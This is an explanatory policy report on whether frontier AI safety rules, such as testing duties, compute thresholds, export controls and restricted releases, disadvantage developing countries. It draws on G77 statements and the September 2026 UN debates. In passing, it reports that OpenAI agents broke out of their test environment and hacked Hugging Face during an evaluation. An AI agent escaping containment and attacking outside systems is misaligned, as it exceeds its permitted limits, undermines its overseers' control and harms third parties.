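# Frontier AI Safety Rules and the Global South: Protection or Barrier to Entry?

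## What are frontier safety requirements, and how could they keep newcomers out?

Frontier AI safety requirements are rules and commitments about how developers test, report on and release frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. Governments want them because these models could help an attacker break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, or because developers could lose control of the models. A few rich countries and China, where most of the leading developers work, write most of the rules. The Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific, has written few of them.

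Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, raised this concern on 23 September 2026. France had convened the UN Security Council that day for its first meeting on safety risks from increasingly capable AI (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). Dar said that Pakistan took calls for pacing seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of frontier AI so that safeguards can keep up. Calls for it were growing, some of them from inside the industry. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform.

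Gatekeeping means control by a few states or companies over who may build or use a technology. Dar argued, as reported in Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), that if a few set the pace while restrictions hold everyone else back, existing divides will widen and a safety agenda could become a strategy of exclusion. How plausible this is depends largely on the restriction.

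### Four kinds of measure

Testing and reporting duties fall on developers. An evaluation, or eval, is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. For example, CyberGym and ExploitGym, both described by The Decoder, test whether AI agents can find and exploit real flaws in software. At the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in 2023, governments and companies agreed that models should be tested both before and after release, with a role for governments where national security is at stake (UK government, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*). Two days before Dar spoke, 22 leaders went further in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked for mandatory testing before deployment by independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks, and for governments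 to share reports of serious incidents. Their appeal is not binding. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments and companies made a similar pledge on 9 November. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is law.

A common way to decide which developers have these duties is to measure compute, the chips and processing work used to train or run AI. Compute is often measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to the governments meeting at the Seoul AI summit. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about the rated speed of a leading AI processor of the early 2020s, would take about 317 years to reach that threshold. Ten thousand such chips running at full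 speed would take about twelve days. A university group or a start-up adapting someone else's small model uses far less compute than this, so the duties don't apply to it.

Compute is a useful basis for safety rules because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it is only a proxy for danger. The alternative is to base duties on what a model proves able to do, as OpenAI's safety policy does. Fortune (2026) reported that the policy's highest risk tier, "critical", commits the company to pause development until it has better controls.

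An export control is a government rule that bans selling a good or providing access to a technology abroad, or requires a licence to do so. For AI chips, the seller must get a licence before shipping to certain destinations or buyers. The foreign buyer has no obligations under the rule and usually no standing to challenge the decision. Governments can also apply export controls to finished models. On 12 June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, to suspend access to two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the country. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that such an order can reach well beyond the developer, since a company that has built a controlled model into its internal tools may have to block its own foreign staff from using them, even indirectly.

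Restricted release means giving a model only to chosen users because its developer or a government judges wider access dangerous. Anthropic did this voluntarily in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security holes. *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, all headquartered in the United States, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations. The argument for restricting release is that it gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers have the same tool. By contrast, anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Once those parameters are public, no developer or government can recall them, so a model cannot be both restricted and open-weight.

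### How a safety rule shuts someone out

In economics, a barrier to entry is a cost or rule that falls more heavily on newcomers than on established firms, whether or not anyone intended it to. Safety rules can create one by imposing fixed costs, denying newcomers access to inputs, denying them access to finished models, or holding them to standards that others have set.

Fixed costs are the most familiar barrier. Suppose, for illustration, that a full round of testing and paperwork costs $2 million whatever the size of the developer. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue would spend 0.02 percent of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million would spend 20 percent. Frontier testing is laborious. Anthropic, outside testers and two governments spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, according to the company's *Statement on the US government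 directive to suspend access* (2026). *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the document describing that model's capabilities runs to 244 pages. Safe testing also needs secure facilities, as shown by the Hugging Face breach, which The Decoder reports happened during an internal OpenAI evaluation. But the Anthropic examples involve one of the richest developers and its most powerful models. They illustrate how large the costs can get for such a company, but are little guide to what a small firm would have to spend under a rule with a sensible threshold.

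Denying developers inputs such as chips can stop them earlier, before they have a model to test. A laboratory in Dhaka could have the engineers and money for a training run and still fail because its supplier cannot get an export licence for the chips. Such cases are hard to judge because most would-be developers in poor countries lack the inputs anyway. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) cite a forecast that the cost of training a leading model will reach $1 billion by 2027, and report that 27 percent of people in low-income countries use the internet. Countries with so few people online face bigger obstacles than export licences, so the controls matter most to countries that could otherwise afford the hardware.

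A newcomer that never intends to train a frontier model may still want to use one, and the June order showed how it could lose access. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone to be sure of complying, so Americans as well as foreign users lost access overnight. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among those cut off, while some early testers such as Cisco kept the preview version. The EU's wealth and alliance with Washington did not protect ENISA, so the risk applies to anyone who depends on a model that another government can switch off, whether in Brussels or Nairobi.

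Standards can exclude newcomers less visibly, because whoever drafts a testing standard chooses the languages of the tests, the harms that count and the evaluators whose certificates regulators will accept. A developer from a country that had no part in the drafting may then have to buy certification abroad, for a test that ignores the languages its users speak. The 2023 testing agreement is an early example. Out-Law News listed Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and Singapore among its signatories; no African or Latin American government signed. The group was much smaller than the 28 countries, including China, that had endorsed the summit's general declaration on AI risk a day earlier.

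### Effect, exclusion and intent

People who call a safety rule unfair may mean that it has unequal effects, that its makers excluded the people it affects from the process, or that its purpose was to protect incumbents. They often switch between these claims within a sentence. Any one of them can be true without the others, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

To measure whether a safety rule affects developers unequally, one needs to know which developers it covers, what share of their income they spend on compliance, whom suppliers turn away, and how many new firms appear with the rule and without it. The number without the rule is the hardest to estimate, because poverty, weak power grids and emigration of talent keep newcomers out even without regulation. An unequal effect may also be worth accepting. Drug trials burden small companies more than large ones, but few people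 would abolish them for that reason.

Records of who drafted a rule, who commented and whose comments changed the text show who was excluded from making it. A list of signatures is weaker evidence, because endorsing a finished text is different from writing one. The presidents of Kenya and South Africa signed the September call that the President of the Republic of Finland published, but Norway and Finland launched it. At the same Security Council meeting, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, said developing countries should not simply receive standards they had no adequate part in creating, as reported in Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). Her complaint concerns legitimacy, which is whether the people a rule affects accept it as rightful because of how it was made or what it achieves. It would still apply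 to a testing standard written entirely in London, even if that standard protected hospitals in Kinshasa very well.

Protectionism is shielding one's own producers from foreign competitors, openly or under another stated purpose. It is a charge about intent and the hardest to prove. Drafting papers, lobbying records and the design of a rule can all support it. For example, the rule might exempt domestic firms but not equally safe foreign ones, or its drafters might have rejected a cheaper rule that would have protected the public just as well.

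Incumbents' support for a rule does little to show that the rule is protectionist. At the Security Council, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for systems of evaluation and verification, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Suspicion is reasonable, because both run companies that could meet such standards sooner than a newcomer could. Yet Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist with no commercial model to defend, went further and called for licensing of frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. A wish to exclude companies is not always protectionist either. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for AI controls, Aguirre (2026) urged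 every country to shut its market to companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements, a proposal aimed at the incumbents of Silicon Valley.

The June order gives a mixed result against these tests. Its effect on foreigners was severe, and Washington took the decision alone. Even the letter to Anthropic did not specify the danger. The company argued that the flaw it believed lay behind the order was minor and that other public models had comparable abilities, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. If the company was right, that would point more to poor judgement in Washington than to a trade motive, because the order damaged a leading American producer. The way access was restored gives more reason to suspect a trade motive. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls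 on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that Mythos 5 returned for a set of US organisations, with the government's approval. That fits a preference for domestic users, but ordinary national-security caution would explain it equally well.

### Whose interests does "Global South" cover?

Okolo and Raji prefer the term "Global Majority", which they define by a shared experience of economic marginalisation and racialisation as well as by region. The closest thing to an organised Global South at the United Nations is the G77, the main negotiating group of developing countries, which speaks jointly with China. Both "Global South" and "Global Majority" include governments that want quite different things from frontier AI rules.

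India has the engineers and the domestic market to build large models, and its government intends to. Jahangir and Hendrix report that its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models at the General Assembly. Trade negotiators call this "policy space", meaning a government's freedom to choose rules that suit its own development needs. Indian developers could one day cross a compute threshold, so the cost of testing and the supply of chips both matter to the government. India is also a customer for foreign models. A few unnamed Indian organisations obtained access to Mythos Preview, according to the Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026).

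Kenya is much further from training a frontier model, and a duty that falls only on frontier developers costs its firms little directly. The rules affect Kenya as a user, which needs access to good models and a way to know whether they are safe. Capacity-building, meaning help with the skills, institutions and infrastructure a country needs to use or govern a technology, is therefore more valuable to Kenya than an exemption from testing. The September call that President William Ruto signed includes a request for governments to ensure that all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. Kenya could also raise barriers of its own. Okolo and Raji describe a 2023 Kenyan bill that would introduce licensing for AI and robotics, which critics fear may hinder innovation.

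The Gulf states are rich members of the G77, and two of them, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, signed the September call. The Gulf states can afford data centres that most of Africa cannot, but they are limited by whether they can get permission to buy the best chips. A rule can therefore decide whether a project in Abu Dhabi goes ahead, even if it seems remote in Lusaka.

China fits the category least well. Its companies build frontier models, its government writes AI rules, and Okolo and Raji put its share of the world's AI patents at 69.7 percent, against 14.2 percent for the United States. It is also the main target of American chip controls, so it has a direct grievance about being denied access to technology. Neither China's nor India's leader was on the list of those who signed the September call at its launch. China has started a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation,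 with Pakistan as a founding member, and Chinese developers offer open-weight models to the same countries that negotiate beside China in New York. Those developers gain customers when American models are hard to get, so China has a commercial interest as well as a grievance when its diplomats object to gatekeeping.

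## What have the G77 and China asked for as a group?

At the United Nations, China speaks about AI both for itself and together with the G77. The G77 began at a UN trade conference in 1964 and represents two thirds of the world's nations, according to the Group of 77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2025). It still spends most of its time on trade, debt and aid. Its leaders addressed AI at a summit in Havana in September 2023, asking for affordable internet connections and "more equitable development, access and use" of AI, according to Prensa Latina's *g77china praises significance of deepening north south cooperation* (2023).

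Eight of the group's later statements, delivered at the UN between August 2025 and July 2026, are entirely about AI. Iraq spoke for the group in 2025 and Uruguay in 2026. The statements show that the group accepts the usual principles of safe AI and wants something in return. They contain almost nothing specifically about frontier AI.

### What the group wants

The first of the eight came on 26 August 2025, when the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose forty experts assess the evidence every year, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to all governments. The Group of 77 (2025) supported both. Its delegates said they had been flexible through eight months of talks, but that nobody should mistake this for willingness to give up their core priorities, "first and foremost" capacity-building. At the Dialogue's launch on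 25 September 2025, the group asked for affordable finance, technology transfer, and impartial science that would help its members gain "technological autonomy".

On 13 January 2026 the Group of 77 argued that talks on AI governance "must be accompanied by adequate financing, capacity-building, and technology transfer", chiefly from developed countries. On 12 February 2026 it backed the experts whom the Secretary-General had chosen for the Panel and regretted that the appointments had gone to a vote.

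The Group of 77's comments of 8 April 2026 on the Dialogue's agenda are more practical. Uruguay's diplomats asked what had become of the travel support for developing countries that the Assembly had provided for in its 2025 resolution, and whether there would be interpreters. They also asked the organisers to keep sessions from overlapping, because many G77 delegations are small. These arrangements directly affect who gets to write rules, because a mission with one official covering AI cannot attend two drafting sessions at once, even if it is invited to both. The group also wanted the agenda to cover the accountability of technology companies, the energy and water that data centres use, and a proposed Global Fund on AI.

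In a statement on 8 May 2026, the Group of 77 objected that a few countries and corporations, "mainly from the North", control the data, infrastructure and computing power behind AI. It asked for affordable and non-discriminatory access to computing resources and "foundational models", the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products. It added that developing countries "must not remain mere consumers of AI technologies". The phrase "mainly from the North" is tactful, since Chinese companies also build frontier models and China was a party to the statement.

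By the time the Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, the Group of 77 was calling AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It set out four priorities:

- permanent capacity-building that reaches regulators, universities and research centres, rather than one-off training courses;
- working arrangements for voluntary finance;
- a Dialogue that puts countries in touch with practical help;
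- better coordination among UN bodies.

None of them would place a duty on a frontier developer.

### The May 2026 statement on safe AI

The Group of 77 came closest to the subject of frontier safety rules on 13 May 2026, at a preparatory session that covered "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". It rejected a single model of governance for every country. It argued that governments should make their different approaches interoperable, so that they work together without being identical. It also said that governments should avoid creating "barriers that could further disadvantage developing countries" and should not impose "standards that many countries may lack the capacity to implement".

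Both phrases are about effects, and the group did not accuse anyone of designing standards to keep developing countries out. It also wrote of what countries can implement, so its complaint is primarily about the capacity of governments and only indirectly about the costs start-ups face. A ministry applying a testing standard needs staff who can judge documents like the 244-page description of Claude Mythos Preview, and many ministries have no such staff.

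The strength of this objection depends on who has to carry out the rule. The lack of trained staff is a serious obstacle if a standard requires every government to check the models on its market. But most of the testing duties now in force or under discussion are closer to a law that requires a handful of developers in California and Hangzhou to test their own largest models, which creates no work for a regulator in Lusaka. The group's warning therefore applies less to these duties than to a future global standard that every country would have to administer.

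Supporters of safety rules would welcome much of the same statement. The group called transparency, accountability and human oversight "essential elements of responsible AI governance", and stressed "meaningful human oversight", especially where AI affects people's rights and well-being. It noted with concern that a few countries and corporations hold most AI capabilities, and it asked for stronger accountability frameworks for the private sector. It said companies should operate transparently and in line with national and international law and "development priorities". Requiring companies to follow development priorities goes beyond safety, because a company could pass every evaluation of dangerous capabilities and still fall short, for example by offering nothing in the languages of the countries where it sells.

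Five days earlier the Group of 77 had gone further on one point, calling voluntary approaches alone "insufficient to address systemic risks". The next sentence in the statement is about discrimination, bias and exclusion, so the group probably had those harms in mind more than an AI-designed weapon or a model that escapes control. That makes the statement weaker support for binding tests of frontier models than an advocate might claim.

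### The price of agreement

Near the end of the 13 May statement, the group said that discussions of accountability and oversight "can only be meaningful if accompanied by concrete efforts" to close technological divides. The efforts it listed were capacity-building, technology transfer on concessional terms, finance, infrastructure and education. In Geneva, the Group of 77 made the same point in milder words. It accepted transparency, human oversight and safeguards against bias, but added that "these principles must be accompanied by concrete support" so that all countries could apply them.

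As part of the bargain, developing countries also want a seat in the forums where others set standards and the freedom to set their own policies. Across the eight statements, the group never threatens to reject a safety rule over a lack of funding. Its strongest language is about participation. On 8 May the Group of 77 described any approach that excludes most of the world's population as "neither sustainable nor acceptable". Under that wording, a rule made without developing countries would be unacceptable even if it were well funded.

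A fair argument for linking rules to resources is that a government gains little from a right to test models or investigate accidents if it can do neither. The argument against is that the link could delay protection that costs developing countries nothing. For example, a developer can test whether its model helps with biological weapons even if no one has funded data centres in those countries. The group's wording leaves room for compromise, because "accompanied by" allows rules and resources to be introduced together and does not require the money to come first.

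The group has also not specified how much money it wants for AI. In the group's 2025 declaration, ministers encouraged the international community, "in particular developed countries", to invest more, but named no sum or deadline. On climate, they pressed developed countries to meet their commitment to mobilise $300 billion a year by 2035. They also invoked "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle that every country shares a duty but richer countries must do more. They did not apply that principle to AI in the declaration's section on digital technology, and it does not appear in the eight statements. Applying it to AI capability would put China among the countries with the heaviest duties, which may be one reason the group has not done so.

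### What the statements leave out

In the eight statements, the group does not refer to frontier AI, compute thresholds or testing before release, and it does not mention chips or export controls by name. The closest it came to asking for evaluations was on 8 May, when the Group of 77 called for AI that is "verifiable" and for "a risk analysis by countries" based on the principles of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. It did not specify what the analysis would test or which models it would cover.

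The Group of 77 softened its wording on restrictions as the Dialogue approached. In April it wanted the meeting to discuss how "unilateral coercive measures" affect developing countries' ability to build and benefit from AI. This is the UN's usual term for sanctions and other economic pressure that a state applies on its own authority. By 8 May the group said more mildly that "measures that restrict technology flows" risked widening the AI divide and "must be carefully examined". That description covers chip controls and would also cover an order like the one that cut foreigners off from Fable 5 a month later. The group dropped the point altogether in Geneva, within a week of Washington's lifting the controls on Anthropic's models.

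The word "protectionism" does not appear in the eight statements either. The group's ministers did use it in the trade paragraphs of their 2025 declaration, where they promised to fight "all forms of protectionism" and criticised protectionist measures by developed countries. In the climate paragraphs they warned that environmental measures must not become "a disguised restriction on international trade". In the AI paragraphs they asked for an open and non-discriminatory environment and encouraged further efforts towards safe, secure and trustworthy AI, but made no accusation of protectionism. A government that calls frontier safety rules protectionist is therefore going further than the group did in its AI statements or in the AI paragraphs of that declaration.

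Catastrophic risk is also missing. In Geneva the Group of 77 praised the Scientific Panel's first report for confirming that computing infrastructure, models and expertise are highly concentrated. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Yoshua Bengio, one of the Panel's chairs, warning at the report's release that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The group did not mention this warning. The dangers it listed were bias, surveillance, manipulation, unemployment, loss of languages, environmental damage and dependence on foreign suppliers.

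### Why the wording stays general

A statement in the group's name has to be acceptable to all its members. A member that dislikes a phrase can usually get it softened, and reusing sentences that everyone accepted last time is the quickest way to agree. The statements of August 2025, January 2026 and April 2026 all close with the hope that AI governance will be "aligned with the aspirations of the Global South". Much of the opening of the Group of 77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2026), adopted on 25 September, matches the previous year's text almost word for word. The drafters corrected the date of a meeting in Algiers from 1964 to 1967. Mariyam Midhfa Naeem (2026), a diplomat from the Maldives, touched on this process in *37th Annual Meeting of Senior Officials of the Group of 77*, two days before ministers adopted the 2025 version. She thanked Iraq for its efforts to reach consensus and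 welcomed "important technical updates" to the paragraphs on climate, oceans and debt.

The group drafts in private, so its reasons for leaving something out can only be inferred, though the members' interests make some easy to guess. China would gain from a sentence condemning chip controls, but a Gulf government waiting for an American export licence has good reason not to sign it. "Measures that restrict technology flows" suits both, because China can read it as a reference to chips and the Gulf government can tell Washington that it names nobody. A sentence in favour of mandatory testing would divide the members differently. Kenya's president has signed a call for such testing, while China and India have their own developers to consider, but all of them can accept "human oversight".

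The G77 is probably also silent on cyberattacks and biological weapons because they fall outside its usual business. It deals with economics and development, and developing countries have traditionally coordinated on security through the Non-Aligned Movement. The G77's silence is therefore weak evidence that its members are unconcerned, particularly since some of the same governments raise such dangers when speaking for themselves.

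General language is a disadvantage for the group, because a rule-maker in Brussels or Washington can agree with every sentence without changing anything. A drafter can't tell from a complaint about "barriers" which threshold to raise or which test to translate.

### The same bargain in UN agreements

The exchange of principles for support also shapes the UN texts that the group helped to negotiate. The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, the first led by the United States on safe, secure and trustworthy systems, and the second led by China on capacity-building. In their 2025 declaration, the G77's ministers specifically welcomed the Chinese-led resolution. They added that developing countries' participation in setting norms, with the UN at the centre, was "fundamentally important" to cooperation on capacity-building.

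The Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement that governments adopted in September 2024, called for the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue, as well as options to finance AI capacity-building. The ministers want governments to carry out the Compact taking into account "different national realities, capacities and levels of development", a phrase that expresses the demand for policy space.

The resolution of August 2025 set up the two bodies after a dispute over who should control the Panel. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, described the dispute in June 2026 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted a loose channel for governments to give the Panel administrative guidance, and more say in nominating its experts. Rich countries strongly opposed any route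 for government influence. Both sides wanted to protect the Panel from large technology companies, although four of its forty members have their main jobs at American ones. Governments could not settle the Panel's working principles in detail, so they adopted a resolution that Oweke calls "vague". Disagreement between blocs can therefore make a text vague, just as disagreement within the G77 does.

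That episode also complicates the group's case for a greater say. More government involvement would have given poorer countries some influence over a body whose findings will affect them, but it would have given the same influence to any government that disliked a finding, including governments with AI companies to protect.

The group has done fairly well on participation. Costa Rica and Spain steered the talks on the resolution, and El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first Dialogue. Saint Kitts and Nevis will chair the second with South Korea, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). A developing country has had one of the two leading roles each time, whereas no African or Latin American government signed the 2023 agreement on testing frontier models. The new chairs must seek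 "common understandings" on priorities before governments review the Compact in September 2027, although the first pair found that views still differ on the scope of AI governance. But the group is best represented in the UN track, which has produced no testing duty for anyone to implement.

The Group of 77 has achieved much less on funding. It welcomed the Secretary-General's report on "innovative" financing options in September 2025 and again in January 2026. In July 2026 it was still asking for someone to put those options into practice, but it asked for voluntary contributions and did not mention the Global Fund, whose absence it had noted in April.

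China and 28 other countries launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in July 2026, giving developing countries a second route to AI support besides the UN. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs presents it as an answer to the Global South's call for AI development and governance. Two months earlier, the G77 had insisted on a central role for the UN. The Chinese organisation is compatible with that role in principle, but a poor country that gets models and training through it would have less reason to wait for the UN to raise funds.

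### The South Centre's more specific list

The South Centre is an intergovernmental research body in Geneva that the G77's ministers call the "think tank of the countries of the South". It can take a position without the agreement of every G77 member, and its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) is more concrete than the group's own statements. It calls on governments to "mandate" technology transfer, establish the Global Fund on AI, and treat a country's training data as a sovereign resource.

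On safety, the South Centre wants developing countries to take a substantive part in setting "AI standards, safety approaches and evaluation frameworks". This goes further than the G77's general request for a place in standard-setting because it includes designing the tests. The Centre also wants these countries to have institutions that can "test, evaluate and verify" AI systems. A government with such an institution could check a foreign developer's safety claims and judge whether a restriction on a model had a sound technical basis, which it must now largely take on trust. The Centre's approach to regulation, "interoperability, not uniformity", is close to the G77's, but the Centre adds that countries need room to test their own approaches to governance.

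The South Centre also asks governments to promote open-source AI, so that developers can adapt systems to local languages and countries can avoid being locked in to one company's technology. The G77's ministers took a similar position in 2025, when they listed freely usable AI models among the "digital public goods" that deserve protection from monopolies. For most models, the request is compatible with safety rules. For example, a small model that helps farmers identify crop disease poses no risk that would justify restricting it.

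The request conflicts with restricted release of frontier models. Neither the South Centre nor the G77 has proposed how to decide when a model is too dangerous to publish. If developing countries do help write the evaluation frameworks, they will have to take a position on that question, and for some models the safety case for restriction may be strong enough to outweigh their own demand for openness.

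## Which developing-country governments want controls, and which fear gatekeeping?

In September 2026, individual governments were blunter than the G77, and they disagreed with one another. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate, compared with five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The leaders of Kenya and South Africa signed a demand for mandatory testing. Pakistan's foreign minister was open to slowing frontier AI development, on conditions. India defended a right to build national models, while Barbados and the Democratic Republic of Congo wanted to help write the rules. Nigeria's vice president warned against fear, and Argentina's president warned against regulation. Several governments held more than one of these positions.

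The evidence is thinner for some countries than for others. Pakistan, the DRC and Liberia spoke at the Security Council's briefing on frontier AI on 23 September. Kenya, South Africa, India, Barbados, Nigeria and Argentina had no Council seat in 2026, so their positions come from Assembly speeches and, for Kenya and South Africa, from the September call for testing that their presidents signed. Such speeches do not commit a government to anything, and Nigeria's has only two paragraphs on AI.

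### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The text that the President of the Republic of Finland published contains three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation".
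- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The leaders also want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". The Call's access guarantee consists only of that sentence and the end of the second demand. A Kenyan official could cite them when asking for help to set up a testing institute. They would help less in asking for chips, computing time or the models themselves, which the G77 had requested in May, because the Call promises none of these and names no fund. The word "mandatory" is also weaker than it looks, because it appears in a demand addressed to companies and the signatories did not commit to passing laws that would require the testing.

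The signatories at the launch came from 20 countries and the European Commission:

| Group | Signatories on 21 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| G77 members | Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, United Arab Emirates |
| Europe | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, Netherlands, Norway, Spain, European Commission |
| Others | Australia, Canada, Kazakhstan, Türkiye |

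In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries, one more than the Finnish list. Other leaders can still join the list.

Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the UAE, a quarter of the signatories, are in the G77. Bahrain, Singapore and the UAE are rich, so of the five only Kenya and South Africa face the shortages of money and skills the G77 complains about. No Latin American, Caribbean or South Asian government signed, and neither did any of the seven most populous developing countries (India, China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh).

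Governments that did not sign were not necessarily refusing to. Some may have disliked the text, and others may have had no time to consider it or no invitation. The United States, Britain, France and Japan did not sign either, as Stanciuc pointed out, yet France convened the Security Council on the same subject two days later, and Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI. The evidence does not show Brazil's view of frontier testing. Brazil joined Kenya, Barbados, India, Canada, Australia and the EU in a declaration supporting multilateralism and UN reform, which Jahangir and Hendrix list among the week's initiatives, but that declaration is not specifically about AI.

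A government's support for the Call is a poor measure of its satisfaction with who writes the rules and how. South Africa's president endorsed the Call, which two Nordic governments launched. Three days after the launch, his foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, told the Assembly that Africa "must have a stake in shaping the rules" for developing and deploying AI. South Africa can want frontier models tested and also want African officials involved in deciding how.

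Türkiye, which is outside the G77, asked for more than the Call contains. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan said on 22 September that a common international legal framework was "long overdue" and urged governments to move faster towards a UN convention on AI. A convention, unlike the Call, would bind the states that ratified it.

### The Security Council briefing

France, which chaired the Council that month, had to explain why a body responsible for international peace should discuss AI safety. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

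Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that the United States described itself as the leader in frontier superintelligence and rejected any push towards international controls. Dunya News reported that President Donald Trump had gone further, calling concerns about AI risk a "hoax".

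The American reply does little for a government worried about gatekeeping. If no international body may set limits, the US government and companies under its jurisdiction keep making the decisions. The June order against Anthropic's models was one such national decision, and foreign governments had no forum in which to contest it.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took the opposite line. He warned against major powers using their lead in AI to pursue "digital hegemony" and argued that AI should be "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International. China also asked for more open-source cooperation and for public regulation and oversight of technology companies. This suited the audience because it offered developing countries both access to AI and control of companies. The two requests are harder to combine than they appear, because no regulator can recall an open-weight model.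 Fu's remarks concerned American dominance more than the testing of Chinese models. The Center on International Cooperation nonetheless lists a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents among that week's developments.

The invited experts and executives gave the gatekeeping complaint more support than the American delegation did. Yoshua Bengio named concentration of power as one of three major threats, alongside catastrophic misuse and loss of control, according to Xinhua. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned about "the asymmetry of powerful AI", including the gap between a few countries and the rest of the world. He proposed more open-source AI, which would also help Hugging Face, because its business depends on people sharing models openly. Sam Altman of OpenAI conceded that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone",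 as quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He wanted democratic governments to shape those decisions and cooperate internationally, which leaves open how much say a government without a frontier developer would have.

Of the poor countries at the meeting, Liberia made the plainest case for early action. According to The News International, its ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, argued that the Council could not wait for a total collapse before organising collective defences, and that technology affecting war, sovereignty and stability was "squarely within the purview of the Council". He also warned against over-regulation and under-regulation, particularly of cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. Liberia has no frontier industry to protect and did not sign the Call, but it still wanted an international body to act early against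 the danger.

### Pakistan's conditions

Ishaq Dar made his remark about gatekeeping in a speech that otherwise favoured a good deal of control. Geo News paraphrased him as saying that humans must remain in charge of limiting "the speed and nature" of AI systems' future capabilities. He also called for guardrails, regulations and governance frameworks to keep AI out of the arms race.

His conditions concern who decides and who has to slow down. He argued that the risks of uncontrolled AI would fall on everyone, so decisions about them "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals". He wanted governments to make those decisions in open UN forums with universal participation.

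Who slows down depends largely on how a pause is designed. If the leading developers stopped at an agreed level of capability for two years while everyone else could still train models below it, the gap between leaders and followers would shrink. Dar's fear makes sense in the reverse case, where the leaders keep what they have and restrictions on chips or models hold back the followers. His objection is therefore much stronger against export controls and selective access than against a testing duty or a cap that applies only to the frontier.

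Dar did not address the delay that the demand for universal participation would cause. The UN's members took months to agree on a scientific panel with no power over any developer. If every state must help set limits before anyone follows them, companies will release several generations of models in the meantime. Pakistan could avoid this problem by supporting interim limits on the leading developers while the wider talks continue, which Dar's speech does not rule out.

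Dar spoke of what a safety agenda could become under certain conditions. His phrase "technological exclusion" describes an outcome, and he did not accuse current pacing advocates of protecting their own companies.

### India's right to build, and demands for a share in the rules

India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended the right to national models and to "deployment strategies consistent with its national goals and priorities", as Jahangir and Hendrix quote him. He added that AI would be part of India's partnership with the Global South, so India presents itself as a supplier to other developing countries as well as a country that wants to catch up.

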